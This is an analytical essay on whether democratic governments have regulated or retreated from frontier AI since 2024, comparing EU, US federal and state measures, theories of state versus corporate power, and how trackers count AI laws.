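# Are democratic governments regulating frontier AI or retreating from it? The evidence since 2024

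## What counts as regulating frontier AI, and what counts as retreat

Frontier AI regulation is the rules that governments apply to developers of the most capable AI models, a small group of companies that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Governments started writing such rules in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Observers have disagreed ever since about whether governments are regulating or retreating, and there is ample evidence for both views. Since 2024, California, New York and Illinois have approved laws aimed specifically at frontier developers, and the European Union has started to apply its own. Over the same period, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order, California's governor vetoed a tougher bill than the one he later signed, and the EU postponed a large part of its AI Act.

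The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine frontier AI laws, bills and codes up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and finds signs of both regulation and retreat. The paper describes international summits that have drifted from safety towards investment and a federal government hostile to state rules, but also growing agreement among legislators on what a frontier developer should have to do. Its conclusion about the American states could support either reading, since the toughest bills failed but modest ones, which stay close to what companies already did, became law.

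### Which models

The first official definition of "frontier" has a small drafting problem. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published by the UK government, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Read literally, that fixes the threshold at the level of November 2023, which a great many models would now meet. Six months later in Seoul, companies signed a set of safety commitments that left out the word "today's", so their definition moves with the technology (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents).

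A definition that changes over time can work in a declaration, but a company needs a firmer one to know whether a law applies to it, preferably before it starts training. Legislators in the United States and Europe have mostly settled on training-compute thresholds. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model, and a legal duty applies when that number exceeds the threshold. The reasoning, as Belfield set it out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), is that governments would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly but often learn of them only after training, or even after release. Compute is a proxy they can check earlier, and using it spares small developers, who cannot afford such large training runs.

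Compute can stand in for capability only while more compute reliably means more capability. Belfield concedes that big algorithmic improvements would weaken this approach. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, similarly argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones covered by S.B. 1047, the state's first frontier AI bill, when he vetoed it in 2024.

The lowest of the common thresholds is 10^23 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model above this threshold will normally count as a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model if it generates language, or images or video from text. GPAI is the EU's term for models that can perform many different tasks and go into many different products. The EU adds a stricter tier at 10^25, above which *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. *Article 3*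 ties that risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models and to harms that can spread at scale. American lawmakers have preferred a threshold of 10^26.

A tenfold difference in a law's compute threshold can decide whether it reaches a few models or several times as many. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the EU's upper threshold and a fifth of the American one. Using estimates made by the research group Epoch AI up to May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are presumably higher, since the three are Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from before 2026. The EU's threshold is also flexible. The Commission can move it or designate a model below it, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model does not belong in that category.

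### Duties, guidance and promises

Almost every set of rules or commitments for frontier AI includes a safety framework, a developer's written plan for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to state at what point a risk would become intolerable, how they would check whether a model was getting close, and which safeguards they would use. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below that point. CSIS found some version of this plan in all nine of the texts it compared, which include state laws, a bill that never became law, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. Nearly the same document can therefore be a legal duty in California and a promise in the Seoul commitments, depending on whether anyone can act when a company ignores it.

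At the Bletchley summit, four large developers agreed to pre-deployment testing, in which a government or outside body examines a model before its general release, but nobody could force them to comply. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (Computer Weekly, 2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) the access they had agreed to. The institute tests frontier models but has no power to regulate them.

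Guidance falls between a duty and a promise, and the EU has all three. The AI Act is binding law. The European Commission describes its guidelines on the Act as "not legally binding", because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission also says it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that disregards them takes a real risk. The Code of Practice for GPAI models is voluntary to sign, but it carries much more weight than a pledge with no law behind it. A company that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while a company that stays out has to justify some other method.

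The United States currently has no such federal statute. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not require licensing, and that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The order may well give officials better access to models than they had before, but it does not impose a binding duty, meaning a legal obligation that an authority or court can enforce.

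Governments can also act against a single company without a law on frontier AI. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to cut non-US citizens off from two Anthropic models. The directive used state power over a developer, but it didn't set a general rule that other developers could read in advance.

Retreat here means cancelling, delaying, narrowing or not enforcing a duty on AI developers, or stopping another government from imposing one. The last of these includes pre-emption, the displacement of US state law by federal law. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed the history for the Carnegie Endowment in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* and found that Congress has typically replaced the state rules it removed with a federal one. The replacement can be strong, as in the 1960s, when Congress took over vehicle emissions from the states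 with a national standard and an exemption for California. But after Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred such state laws and substituted a far weaker federal standard.

The AI moratorium that the Senate defeated in July 2025 fits neither precedent, because it would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws without replacing them. Blocking a duty imposed by a state is, by itself, a retreat. An equally strong federal duty would fully offset that retreat, and a weaker one would offset part of it.

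### Building models and using them

Many apparent contradictions in this field come from failing to distinguish two kinds of rules. Some rules bind the company that builds a model, however people later use it. Others govern particular uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, or making political advertisements.

The number of AI laws that states passed in 2024, whatever their merits, is poor evidence that states were regulating frontier AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that forty-one states passed 107 such laws that year. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other non-consensual sexual imagery, and seventeen had restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen had set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen had funded research into its use. Only Colorado put significant requirements on developers, and its law applies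 to systems that make consequential decisions in areas such as housing and employment, so it only partly counts as frontier regulation.

The same confusion can make a restriction look milder than it is. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, would let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and their control over how state agencies use AI. But it would also forbid states to regulate "AI development" or to penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The frontier laws in California and New York regulate development, so the framework would override them.

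Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, because it is a national industry with huge up-front costs and large economies of scale. They suggest that Congress begin with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The White House asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and no new rulemaking body, and its recommendations include no safety duty for frontier developers. The disagreement is more about whether there should be binding rules than about which level of government should set them.

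### The position in 2023 and 2024

Any claim about direction needs a starting point, and four events between October 2023 and June 2024 usually supply it.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created a real but narrow duty to report (Federal Register, 2023). It used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to direct the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a capacity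 of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days at full capacity. A company had to share alarming test results, but nothing in this part of the order stopped it from releasing the model.

The Bletchley summit opened two days later. There, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances (UK government, 2023). They "encouraged" developers to be transparent but imposed no duties on companies. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary commitments, and 27 governments agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

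Most regulators had issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, but the EU chose binding rules. Its AI Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

In September Belfield wrote that "Frontier AI regulation is now government policy" in the United States, China, the EU and the UK, and sketched a next stage in which regulators would approve training runs in advance. This was a fair description of the mood, but it overstated the law. The EU's duties for GPAI models would not apply until August 2025, and the UK had an institute without regulatory powers. Of the four landmarks, only Biden's order already put a duty on frontier developers, and Trump could easily revoke it on his first day in office because it rested on a president's signature.

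Whether governments seem to be retreating therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Most of what followed looks like a retreat from the ambitions of 2023, when OpenAI itself was calling for governments to license powerful models, but it looks more like a beginning when compared with the duties that actually bound frontier developers in 2024. The 2024 baseline is better for judging what governments have done, because the earlier ambitions were never enforceable. The 2023 baseline is still useful for seeing what governments gave up on.

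### Five measures of direction

Single verdicts such as "Europe is backing down" tend to hide several separate changes. Five measures help to keep them apart:

1. Duties in force: the binding duties that apply to frontier developers now, leaving out bills, pledges and laws whose start date lies ahead.
2. Strictness: which companies and risks a duty covers, and how much it demands of them.
3. Dates: whether a duty began to apply when the law first said it would.
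4. Enforcement: whether an authority has used its powers, from a request for information up to a fine.
5. Capacity: whether the government has the staff, money, expertise, legal powers and access to models that its rules presuppose.

Strictness is the hardest to judge. S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have bound operators of computing clusters and auditors as well as developers, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Its successor, S.B. 53, binds only developers, has no shutdown rule, and reserves its main requirements for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It is weaker than S.B. 1047 but stricter than the law California had before. CSIS calls the common measures a minimum that everyone could accept, but writing existing company practice into law still changes something, because a company can drop a voluntary practice whenever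 it becomes inconvenient but cannot lawfully drop a statutory duty.

Capacity should be assessed separately because governments find it easier to create institutions than to make them competent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a China-based body with international contributors, assessed 24 countries and found most relatively well prepared in laws and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. It is only a rough guide, because the sample includes non-democracies and the scoring relies on public information. The American order of June 2026 has the same weakness on a small scale. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse it is supposed to lead.

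The EU's July 2026 amendment of the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, was a retreat by some measures but not by others. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) sets out the changes. The amendment delayed rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. These delays are a clear retreat on dates for rules about using AI. The timetable did not change for the duties on developers of GPAI models or for the Commission's power to fine those developers, which began on 2 August 2026. The amendment also gave more legal powers to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the GPAI rules. For certain AI systems built on GPAI models, the office can now conduct inspections and impose periodic penalties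 of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

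## Theory: why states might lose power over AI firms, and the replies

People who expect governments to lose control of AI companies and people who expect the opposite can both cite the Digital Omnibus as evidence. Those who expect governments to lose control disagree about the cause. Companies might escape control because they are too rich, because they know too much, because the law changes too slowly, because they can leave, or because they are based in another country. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different kind of retreat, and some are much better supported than others.

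### Companies as sovereigns

The political analyst Ian Bremmer gave the worry its best-known name in 2021, when he described a "technopolar" world in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. In such a world a handful of technology companies are powers in their own right, alongside states. Bremmer, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, looks back on the three futures he sketched at the time. In two of them companies came out on top, and in the other a technological cold war let states take back control. His case for corporate power over AI runs roughly as follows:

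1. Governments depend on systems that private companies run, such as clouds, satellites and cybersecurity.
2. A company that runs such a system can make decisions that once belonged to states.
3. Advanced AI needs data, compute and talent that only a few companies have, and no government can write rules fast enough to restrain them.
4. Companies, rather than parliaments, will therefore make the main decisions about AI.

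Bremmer's main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. Months later Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval assets, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. This is good evidence that a company can make a military decision in wartime, but weaker evidence that states have lost control. Ukraine had no authority over an American company, and although the US government had plenty, nothing in Bremmer's account shows that it tried to order Musk to extend coverage rather than persuade him.

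He also dismisses the counter-evidence too quickly. He mentions the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, American antitrust lawsuits and state privacy laws, and concludes that none of them "changed who writes the rules of the digital world". But the EU acts and the state privacy laws are rules of the digital world, and governments wrote them. It is hard to see what would count against his thesis if new binding statutes don't, so his argument here assumes its conclusion.

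By 2025 Bremmer had revised his view. States had reasserted their power, with Washington banning exports of advanced chips, blacklisting Chinese companies and spending billions to move supply chains back to the United States. Some technology leaders who had once hoped to escape the state were now trying to capture it, partly because AI cannot grow to full scale without state support. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Bremmer calls the result a "hybrid Leviathan", in which public institutions serve the goals of a narrow technology elite. He now sees two poles, a United States where companies shape policy and a China where they serve the Communist Party. Europe, between them, wants digital sovereignty but lacks the companies to support it.

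The revised thesis fits events better than the original, mostly because it allows for a state that coerces companies. But it is harder to test, because a government that drops a rule can be seen as captured, while one that bullies a company can be seen as the state half of the fusion. To be testable, the thesis has to predict favouritism, with light treatment for companies close to the government and harsh treatment for the rest. The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to lift limits on military use of its models, fits that prediction. It fits the 2021 thesis badly, since a sovereign company should be harder to punish.

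In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) explain why both versions can look right at once. They argue that states and AI companies can strengthen each other rather than compete for a fixed amount of power. Governments can provide subsidies, chips and favourable rules, and companies can provide surveillance tools, weapons and economic growth. A government may therefore gain power over its AI companies while helping them gain power over everybody else. The important question for regulation is whether any of this leads to a binding duty on the companies.

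### Money and knowledge

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal argues that states might lose power over AI firms because governments trail the firms in both funding and technical progress. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. Public money drove earlier technologies such as nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are now the main sources of progress in AI, which makes them indispensable to governments.

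The comparison is rough because one figure leaves out defence, the other covers much more than research, and the years don't quite match. Better accounting would probably still leave a huge gap, but that gap implies a loss of power only if whoever pays for a technology controls it, which is often false. Governments regulate medicines, aircraft and banks while spending far less than those industries do. Money matters more when a government wants to build a public alternative or hire people the companies also want.

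Segal argues more convincingly that companies understand their models better than regulators do, so a sudden jump in capability could catch a government unprepared, or a serious weakness could go unnoticed. As an example of how companies preserve this advantage, Singh and Reuel cite OpenAI's decision not to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or data.

Governments can reply that they have the power to require disclosure by law. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order as the start of a much closer relationship between state and developer. But officials still need the skill to understand what companies disclose, and a company will nearly always learn about its own model first. Governments may therefore use their authority late or badly, but the knowledge gap does not show that they lack it.

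Another risk is that companies' own standards could pre-empt or constrain the government's, because legislators who can't judge what a safe model requires will tend to copy companies that say they can. The American state laws lend this some support, since they stayed close to company practice.

### Slow law

Bremmer argues that even if governments could write rules for today's models, the rules would be out of date before they applied. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, agrees about Europe in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, describing the AI Act as a snapshot of the best and worst assumptions of 2023. The reasoning is that models change within months, legislation takes years, and a rule for old models does little about new ones.

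How well a rule covers new models depends on what it requires. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations or a list of known hazards can become outdated quickly, but a duty to test each new model before release and report serious incidents applies even to models that nobody had imagined when the law passed. Legislators can also leave the details most likely to become outdated to someone else, as the EU did with its adjustable compute threshold and its Code of Practice, which is reviewed every two years.

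Slowness still does the most damage in those details. Christoph (2026) points out in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that methods for evaluating models are advancing faster than the formal standards that would make the results comparable. European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to finish their AI Act standards by late 2026, but even those standards mainly cover high-risk uses, not GPAI models. A law may therefore require evaluations for years before there is an agreed standard for doing them well.

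A government can also act quickly when its legislature is slow. According to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. The US government issued an export-control directive on 12 June, and by the next morning both models were unavailable. No legislature could have acted that fast, but the directive did not need new legislation. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials had improvised the decision. If technology does develop faster than legislation, executive discretion will probably replace general rules.

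### Withholding models and moving away

A company that dislikes a rule can, in theory, refuse to serve the country that made it. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax, content moderation or regulation. Singh and Reuel add that companies could threaten to relocate. Their example is Singapore, whose government is exposed to decisions by global companies because the technology industry produced 17.7% of GDP in 2024. If a country needs a company more than the company needs it, the government will back down, perhaps before the company makes a threat.

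That holds for small markets, but it is much less clear for the EU, whose 450 million consumers a frontier developer would hate to lose. Moving is harder still. According to the Cairo Review, the leading American developers are tied to their surroundings by cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals, business customers and a specialised labour market. Singh and Reuel make a similar point about electricity. They cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use around 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double the level at the time of the forecast. Developers often draw that power from state-owned grids, and although a company can move its headquarters fairly easily, it can't take its power supply with it.

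The events of 2026 also complicate the idea that companies are holding countries to ransom. Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, only to selected partners. According to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the first list included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic then wanted to expand access, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. The export-control directive in June went further. Anthropic chose the first list, but the government then obstructed its efforts to serve foreigners.

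Countries that depend on American models therefore have at least as much reason to worry about being cut off by Washington as by the developers. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that alignment with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and recommends coordination among the countries left out.

Some of those countries could retaliate. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that countries refused access should be willing to stop sending AI chips to the United States and turn to China. Leicht accepts that countries with a large role in the chip supply chain have leverage, but thinks using it would be economic suicide. Both may be right, since a threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the country that made it.

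### Countries with no frontier developer

Leicht's larger argument concerns every country except the United States and China. It is the most important sceptical argument for Europe, because it accepts that governments can be strong and denies only that these governments are strong in the relevant way:

1. A government that hosts a frontier developer can tax it, take it over or shut it down. Other governments depend mainly on controlling access to their markets.
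2. Market access works best as a lever while a subject is obscure. Officials can then build up rules and habits of compliance that survive later opposition, as they did with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.
3. AI is no longer obscure. Voters and leaders care about it, and Washington watches closely who gives orders to American technology companies.
4. A developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask Washington for help, and the foreign government, fearing retaliation, will probably give way.
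5. Countries without a frontier developer therefore cannot constrain how others build frontier models.

He concludes that campaigners in such countries should stop trying to regulate development and work on adopting AI well and defending against its misuse.

Leicht concedes that rules about market entry can amount to rules about development, because building a wholly separate product for one market isn't feasible. He also exempts the GPAI duties from his harshest criticism of the AI Act, and calls the safety chapter of the Code of Practice a very effective tool for implementing them. His argument therefore rests on a prediction that the EU, though able to write such rules, will not enforce them once they hurt.

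Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the sceptical case with data in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. An AI middle power is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but matters as a market or rule-maker. They read the legal texts of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, as of July 2026, and recorded what each provision required and of whom. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

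This supports a weaker claim than Leicht's, because a missing law can mean that a government tried and failed, expected to fail, or never wanted the law. Schwab and colleagues also found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding duties in the sample, while countries with larger AI industries mostly prefer voluntary approaches. None of the four has enacted its bill. Still, if lack of power were the whole explanation, we would not expect countries with so little leverage to draft some of the most demanding rules.

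A proper test requires a country or bloc that imposes a burdensome duty, a developer that resists it, and an American government that sides with the developer. So far only the EU could provide such a test, and its power to fine GPAI developers is only months old. Leicht also assumes that the American government will help the developer. This is generally plausible, since American politicians of both parties have little to gain from letting the EU fine American companies, but it is less certain for a company that is fighting the American government in court.

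In his essay on the periphery, Leicht goes further and predicts that countries without frontier AI could fall permanently behind. His stated premises include rapid progress towards a radically transformed economy, with American developers taking most of the gains. He also assumes that the best models keep a decisive advantage over models a few months older, but admits that this remains to be seen. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* treats the same question as a central uncertainty. The United States gains great leverage over other countries if frontier models pull away from openly available ones, but losing access to the frontier matters less if the openly available models stay close.

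Leicht thinks the followers will struggle because computing costs are rising and Chinese companies seem to be giving up on open release. But Fried quotes a June 2026 analysis by the Center for a New American Security that describes at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems that anyone can download. This casts enough doubt on the claim about open release that Leicht's conclusion should not be given much weight on its own.

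Even the lack of a frontier developer may not be permanent. Tom Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, reports Leicht's estimate that a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. If that is roughly right, hosting a developer is partly a political choice, though a very expensive one.

### Whether EU rules reach the whole world

If the EU could change how developers build the models they sell everywhere, the lack of a European frontier company would matter less. The theory that it could is called the Brussels effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes several meanings of the term. Other legislatures may copy an EU law, or companies may apply it worldwide because that is easier than running two systems.

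Few countries have copied the EU's AI rules. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru has two AI laws resembling the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. For frontier AI, though, the behaviour of a few companies matters more than how many countries copy the EU. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* sets out conditions under which companies would be expected to apply EU rules abroad. The EU must have the capacity to design and impose the rules, the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and regulation must not reduce demand much. The product must also be indivisible, because otherwise a company can sell one version in Europe and another everywhere else.

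Joel Christoph doubts the last condition. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his April 2026 article, the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data. After paying for that, they had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. AI is different because a developer can offer the same trained model everywhere and vary only the documentation. It can give European customers full risk assessments and give others the legal minimum, and keeping two sets of documents is cheap compared with building the model.

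Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group, reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than it seems. Christoph makes an exception for frontier GPAI models, the ones Iradukunda has in mind, where reducing a risk may eventually require changes to the model, provided that the EU specifies its requirements early enough. They disagree mostly about how many of the Code's measures really change a model, and the measures differ in this respect. A developer can't protect a model's weights from theft for Europeans only, and training that removes a dangerous ability removes it for everyone.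 But reports to the AI Office need not affect anyone outside Europe, and a developer could switch on some filters and monitoring in one region only.

The June 2026 directive against Anthropic was about foreign users but accidentally affected users everywhere. According to Fried, the company could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched the two models off for everyone, including Americans. But location is easier to check than citizenship, and the restricted release of Mythos showed that a developer can choose its customers individually when it wants to.

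There is little direct evidence about company behaviour. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found only faint traces of the AI Act in developers' privacy documents, and only Mistral, a French company, referred to it explicitly. That counts slightly against a Brussels effect, though privacy policies are unlikely to show changes in safety testing. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* judged it too early to measure the Act's worldwide influence. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expected the Code to push developers towards safer practices, but this was a forecast made in the week of publication.

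Christoph himself thinks the EU can have influence in another way. In his February article, he imagines a compliance team choosing between one evaluation report that regulators everywhere can use and five separate packages. If the EU's format were clear and easy to follow, companies would adopt it to save work, and regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could rely on the results without repeating the tests. This could work even if compliance is divisible. However, it would spread a way of documenting safety, which doesn't ensure that the models are safe.

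Leicht's objection applies to all of these routes. A Brussels effect can only spread rules that the EU insists on. If the Commission gives way whenever a duty becomes expensive, companies will apply a lighter duty worldwide, or no duty at all.

### What governments can do to a company

The general reply to these worries is that states have powers that companies lack. Singh and Reuel list many of them. Governments can sue, fine or break up a company, restrict its exports, refuse to buy its products, limit its access to chips, energy and public computing facilities, and require outside safety tests. They can back all of this with courts and, ultimately, force. A developer with buildings, staff and bank accounts in a country cannot ignore that country's government for long.

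Wealth alone doesn't change this. Singh and Reuel cite a 2023 paper by Coroado, who does not expect big technology companies to replace states, because companies with economic power don't aim to replace political power and may not be able to. At least one company has exercised the powers of a state, however. The British East India Company had a private army, governed territory and collected taxes, but the British Crown took over its Indian territories in 1858.

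*AI Researchers Don't Understand the State*, a blog post by testdrivenzen, applies the same idea to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The post argues that many AI researchers imagine a race among companies and treat governments as background. But a company that won the race would still have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. According to the post, that would require control of every government on Earth, which governments would not allow. This is a good objection to a company acting alone, but it assumes that governments would notice in time, and it doesn't rule out the winner acting together with a government.

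The Cairo Review considers such a partnership the most likely course in the United States. It describes a gradual path:

- First the government gains visibility, through reporting and model evaluations.
- Then it gains a say over who may use certain models and when developers may release them.
- After that come classified versions, military dependence and priority access to chips and power.

The article expects formal nationalisation only if these measures fail or a crisis strikes. Taking over a developer would raise hard questions about compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and the constitution, so it expects companies to stay private while working increasingly like defence contractors. It calls this soft nationalisation and says the process is already under way. The process could speed up if a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learn about a major advance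 too late, the military comes to rely on frontier models, or China makes a breakthrough.

This argument shows that states *can* control AI companies, at least in the case of the United States, but it gives little reason to think that they will regulate them. Coroado denies that companies will replace states but adds that they may "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore political power". A captured government would keep all of its formal powers but might not use them against the companies. Using those powers also has drawbacks. Segal fears that a heavy-handed American government would slow innovation and make foreigners distrust American AI, and according to The Cairo Review, each intervention will make open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive.

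The case for state supremacy is also much stronger for some states than for others. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Most other democracies control courts and markets but not the main developers or their computing power.

A government can absorb a company without regulating it. A government that depends on a developer for intelligence work, or owns shares in it, has reasons to protect that developer from fines and awkward disclosures. It can also get early access to new models without any binding duty, as under the June 2026 order. The Cairo Review predicts that state control will grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. A state can therefore be strong and still retreat from regulation.

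### What each theory predicts

Most of these writers did not frame their arguments in terms of duties, strictness, dates, enforcement or capacity, so many of the predictions below are inferences from their premises. The theories differ most on enforcement. Several allow for new laws, including some that predict those laws will achieve little.

| Theory | Duties in force | Strictness | Dates | Enforcement | Capacity |
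|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technopolar world, 2021 (Bremmer) | Few that constrain the largest companies | Close to what companies accept | Slip under company pressure | Rare and without lasting effect | Falls further behind |
| Fusion of state and technology companies, 2025 (Bremmer) | Few general duties, many individual deals | Light for the government's allies | Depend on political favour | Selective, against uncooperative companies | Serves the government's own goals |
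| Spending and knowledge gaps (Segal) | Possible on paper | Close to existing company practice | Slip when officials lack expertise | Relies on what companies disclose | The main weakness |
| Slow law (Bremmer, Leicht) | Arrive after the models they were meant for | Outdated in technical detail | Late | Executive orders overtake statutes | Lags on technical standards |
| Withholding and relocation (Segal, Singh and Reuel) | Fewer in small, dependent markets | Lower where a company can easily leave | Slip after threats | Stops when access is at risk | No clear prediction |
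| No developer, no control (Leicht) | Possible in the EU, rare in other middle powers | Too low to provoke Washington | Slip when Washington objects | Stops once a duty becomes costly | Matters less than political leverage |
| EU rules travel with the model (Iradukunda) | EU duties shape practice worldwide | Rises towards the EU level everywhere | EU dates matter worldwide | EU action changes models sold elsewhere | The AI Office's limits have worldwide effects |
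| Compliance splits by market (Christoph) | Bind mainly within the EU, with a possible exception for frontier models | Varies by market | Early EU requirements have more influence | Changes documents more than models | Shared formats save regulators work |
| State supremacy (Singh and Reuel, The Cairo Review) | Can appear quickly, often as orders or contracts | High where security is at stake | Crises set the pace | Forceful in the host country | Grows fastest in security agencies |

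## Counts: what trackers of AI laws and policies show

By the best-known count of AI laws, the United States regulates AI more than any other large economy. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), counts 25 national AI laws in the United States between 2016 and 2025, compared with 17 in South Korea, 10 each in France and Japan, and 9 in Italy. The ranking has no row for the European Union, so the AI Act is not included in any total.

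Stanford's count correctly measures how many AI statutes national legislatures have passed, which is worth knowing, but it has very little to do with whether the law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to do anything. Other trackers use different counting rules, and their results differ so much that a reader can find a number to support almost any view of where regulation is heading.

### Laws passed by national legislatures

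Stanford HAI takes its raw data from Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker*, a database of digital policy. The database covers the G20, the EU's member states and Switzerland, but Stanford HAI uses only the G20 countries. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), software searches legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and AI-based analysis and manual checks then pick out the relevant laws. A law enters the count only when enacted, and only once, however many AI provisions it contains.

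G20 countries passed no AI laws in 2016 and 11 in 2025. Stanford HAI highlights four from 2025. The American Take It Down Act makes it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. Italy's law sets national principles in line with the AI Act, Japan's promotes AI research and use, and South Korea's combines industrial support with safety duties. Only the Korean law singles out highly capable models by their training compute, but each of the four counts as one law. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

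Worse, a retreat from regulation can raise the count. Stanford HAI separately counts US federal "regulations" on AI, a category that includes executive orders, and reports growth from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58. These include the January 2025 order directing agencies to suspend or rescind conflicting actions taken under Biden's AI order, and the December 2025 order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The 58 also include a Commerce Department rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Federal policy in 2025 moved toward less control over AI developers, so the count of 58 is misleading as a measure of that control.

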